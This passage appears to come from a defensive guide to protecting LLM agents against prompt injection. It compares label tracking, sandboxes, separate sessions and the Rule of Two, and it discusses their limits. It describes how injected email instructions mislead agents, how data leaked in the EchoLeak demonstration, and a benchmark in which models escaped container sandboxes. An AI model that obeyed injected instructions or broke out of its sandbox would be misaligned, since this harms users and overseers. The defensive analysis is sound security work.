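LLMbda, a programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, tracks labels through every operation and has machine-checked security proofs. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks illustrate that sound label tracking doesn't guarantee that the policies forbid every harmful action.

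### Coarser measures

A company that can't track labels through every step can instead block whole routes that data could take. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) summarises work by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who take this approach, recommending designs that prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

| Measure | Sinks it covers | What it leaves open |
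|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with a list of permitted destinations | Connections from code, and web requests made inside the sandbox | Mail and other tools outside the sandbox, shared places that tools can write to, and the agent's answer |
| Separate sessions for private and untrusted material | Every sink, against injected instructions that seek private data | Mistakes in the private session, and anything that passes between the two |
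| Rule of Two | Depends on what the session gives up | Harm that needs only the two remaining abilities |

#### Sandboxes

The safest list of permitted destinations for the script that adds up Mara's invoices is an empty one. A script that installs software needs to contact at least one site, and data could leak through any site on the list. In the EchoLeak demonstration, data left through an approved Microsoft service that fetched pages from other sites.

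A sandbox must also prevent the agent from escaping. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited planted weaknesses in containers, a common kind of sandbox. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review focused mainly on limiting outbound connections. A system called ceLLMate checks browser agents' web requests instead of their clicks, because an action can change a website only if a request reaches it.

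#### Separate sessions

Mara could have one session read suppliers' emails and another work on payroll, with no shared memory. An instruction in an email would then not reach the session that holds the salary data unless Mara copied text into it from the email session. The payroll session could still send salary data to the wrong person by mistake. IsolateGPT, another system in Rashidi's review, separates an agent's applications and lets them communicate only through controlled interfaces. It added less than 30% to the running time of most requests tested.

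#### The Rule of Two

Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" in 2025, and Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, covered it that November. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- processing untrusted input;
- accessing private data or sensitive systems;
- changing something or communicating externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should start a new session or work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers changes such as deleting files, which can cause harm without leaking data.

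If the agent gives up external communication and changes, it can't send data out through its tools, but the program that displays its answer must not load outside images either. If it gives up private data, it has nothing secret to send, but its sinks stay open and a misled agent could still post something embarrassing in Mara's name. Giving up untrusted input stops injection, but the agent could still send data to any sink by mistake. Under the rule, Mara would have to supervise any reply to a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice.

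### Objections and replies

#### Labels spread until they block useful work

The designers mainly respond by hiding data in variables and labeling individual fields instead of whole messages. This works when an agent can choose its steps without reading the data. Costa and colleagues classified only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but 43.8% of its banking tasks as requiring the agent to read data before choosing its steps.

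If Mara asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list in an email, the email determines the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) lists such tasks among those that two-model designs can't perform. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise attributed most of the CaMeL agents' task failures to having to commit to a plan before seeing any data.

Prudentia lets the user endorse the email, which means marking it as trusted. If the list has ten items, Mara would answer one question instead of approving ten calls. But if she overlooks a false item, the host will treat it as trusted too.

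#### Someone has to decide when data may be released

Strict labels would keep payroll data inside the company, but the accountant needs the total. Lowering a confidentiality label is called declassification, and the labels alone cannot determine when it is appropriate. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify data in Prudentia but decided against it, because whether to release data depends on the situation. Mara may want the accountant to have the total today without making it available for every later email, so Prudentia asks her to approve the particular call instead.

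This leaves the decision to someone who knows the purpose, but it brings back the approval prompts that labels were meant to reduce. In a passage Willison quotes, the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that users must "codify and specify security policies and maintain them", and that users may tire of being asked. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to write.

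#### Services ignore the labels

If the assistant saves salaries in an ordinary spreadsheet, the file doesn't record who may read them. The next agent to open it needs a label with that information from another source. FIDES wraps each tool in a small program that assigns a label, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely.

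A host can give data of unknown origin the strictest label, which is safe but blocks more work. It could also run a document through an injection detector and mark it as trusted if the detector finds nothing, but the guarantee then depends on the detector's reliability. Multi-CaMeL preserves labels between its own agents but can't make an outside supplier's system enforce them.

#### Permitted destinations can receive the wrong data

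Reader sets help with a case that capabilities alone don't solve. If only Mara and one supplier may read that supplier's prices, the host refuses to send the prices to a competitor, even though the assistant may write to both companies.

Controls on where data may go don't help when the recipient is allowed to read the data but the content is wrong. Costa and colleagues give an example in which an email causes the separate model to produce an empty summary, which FIDES then sends to the right person. Where the accuracy of the content matters, they suggest requiring the message body to be trusted too. The agent could then no longer send summaries of strangers' emails, even if that was its whole task.

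Labels also don't prevent Mara from working out the new marketing employee's salary from two monthly pay totals, because anyone allowed to read both totals may also read the difference between them, and she is allowed to read both.
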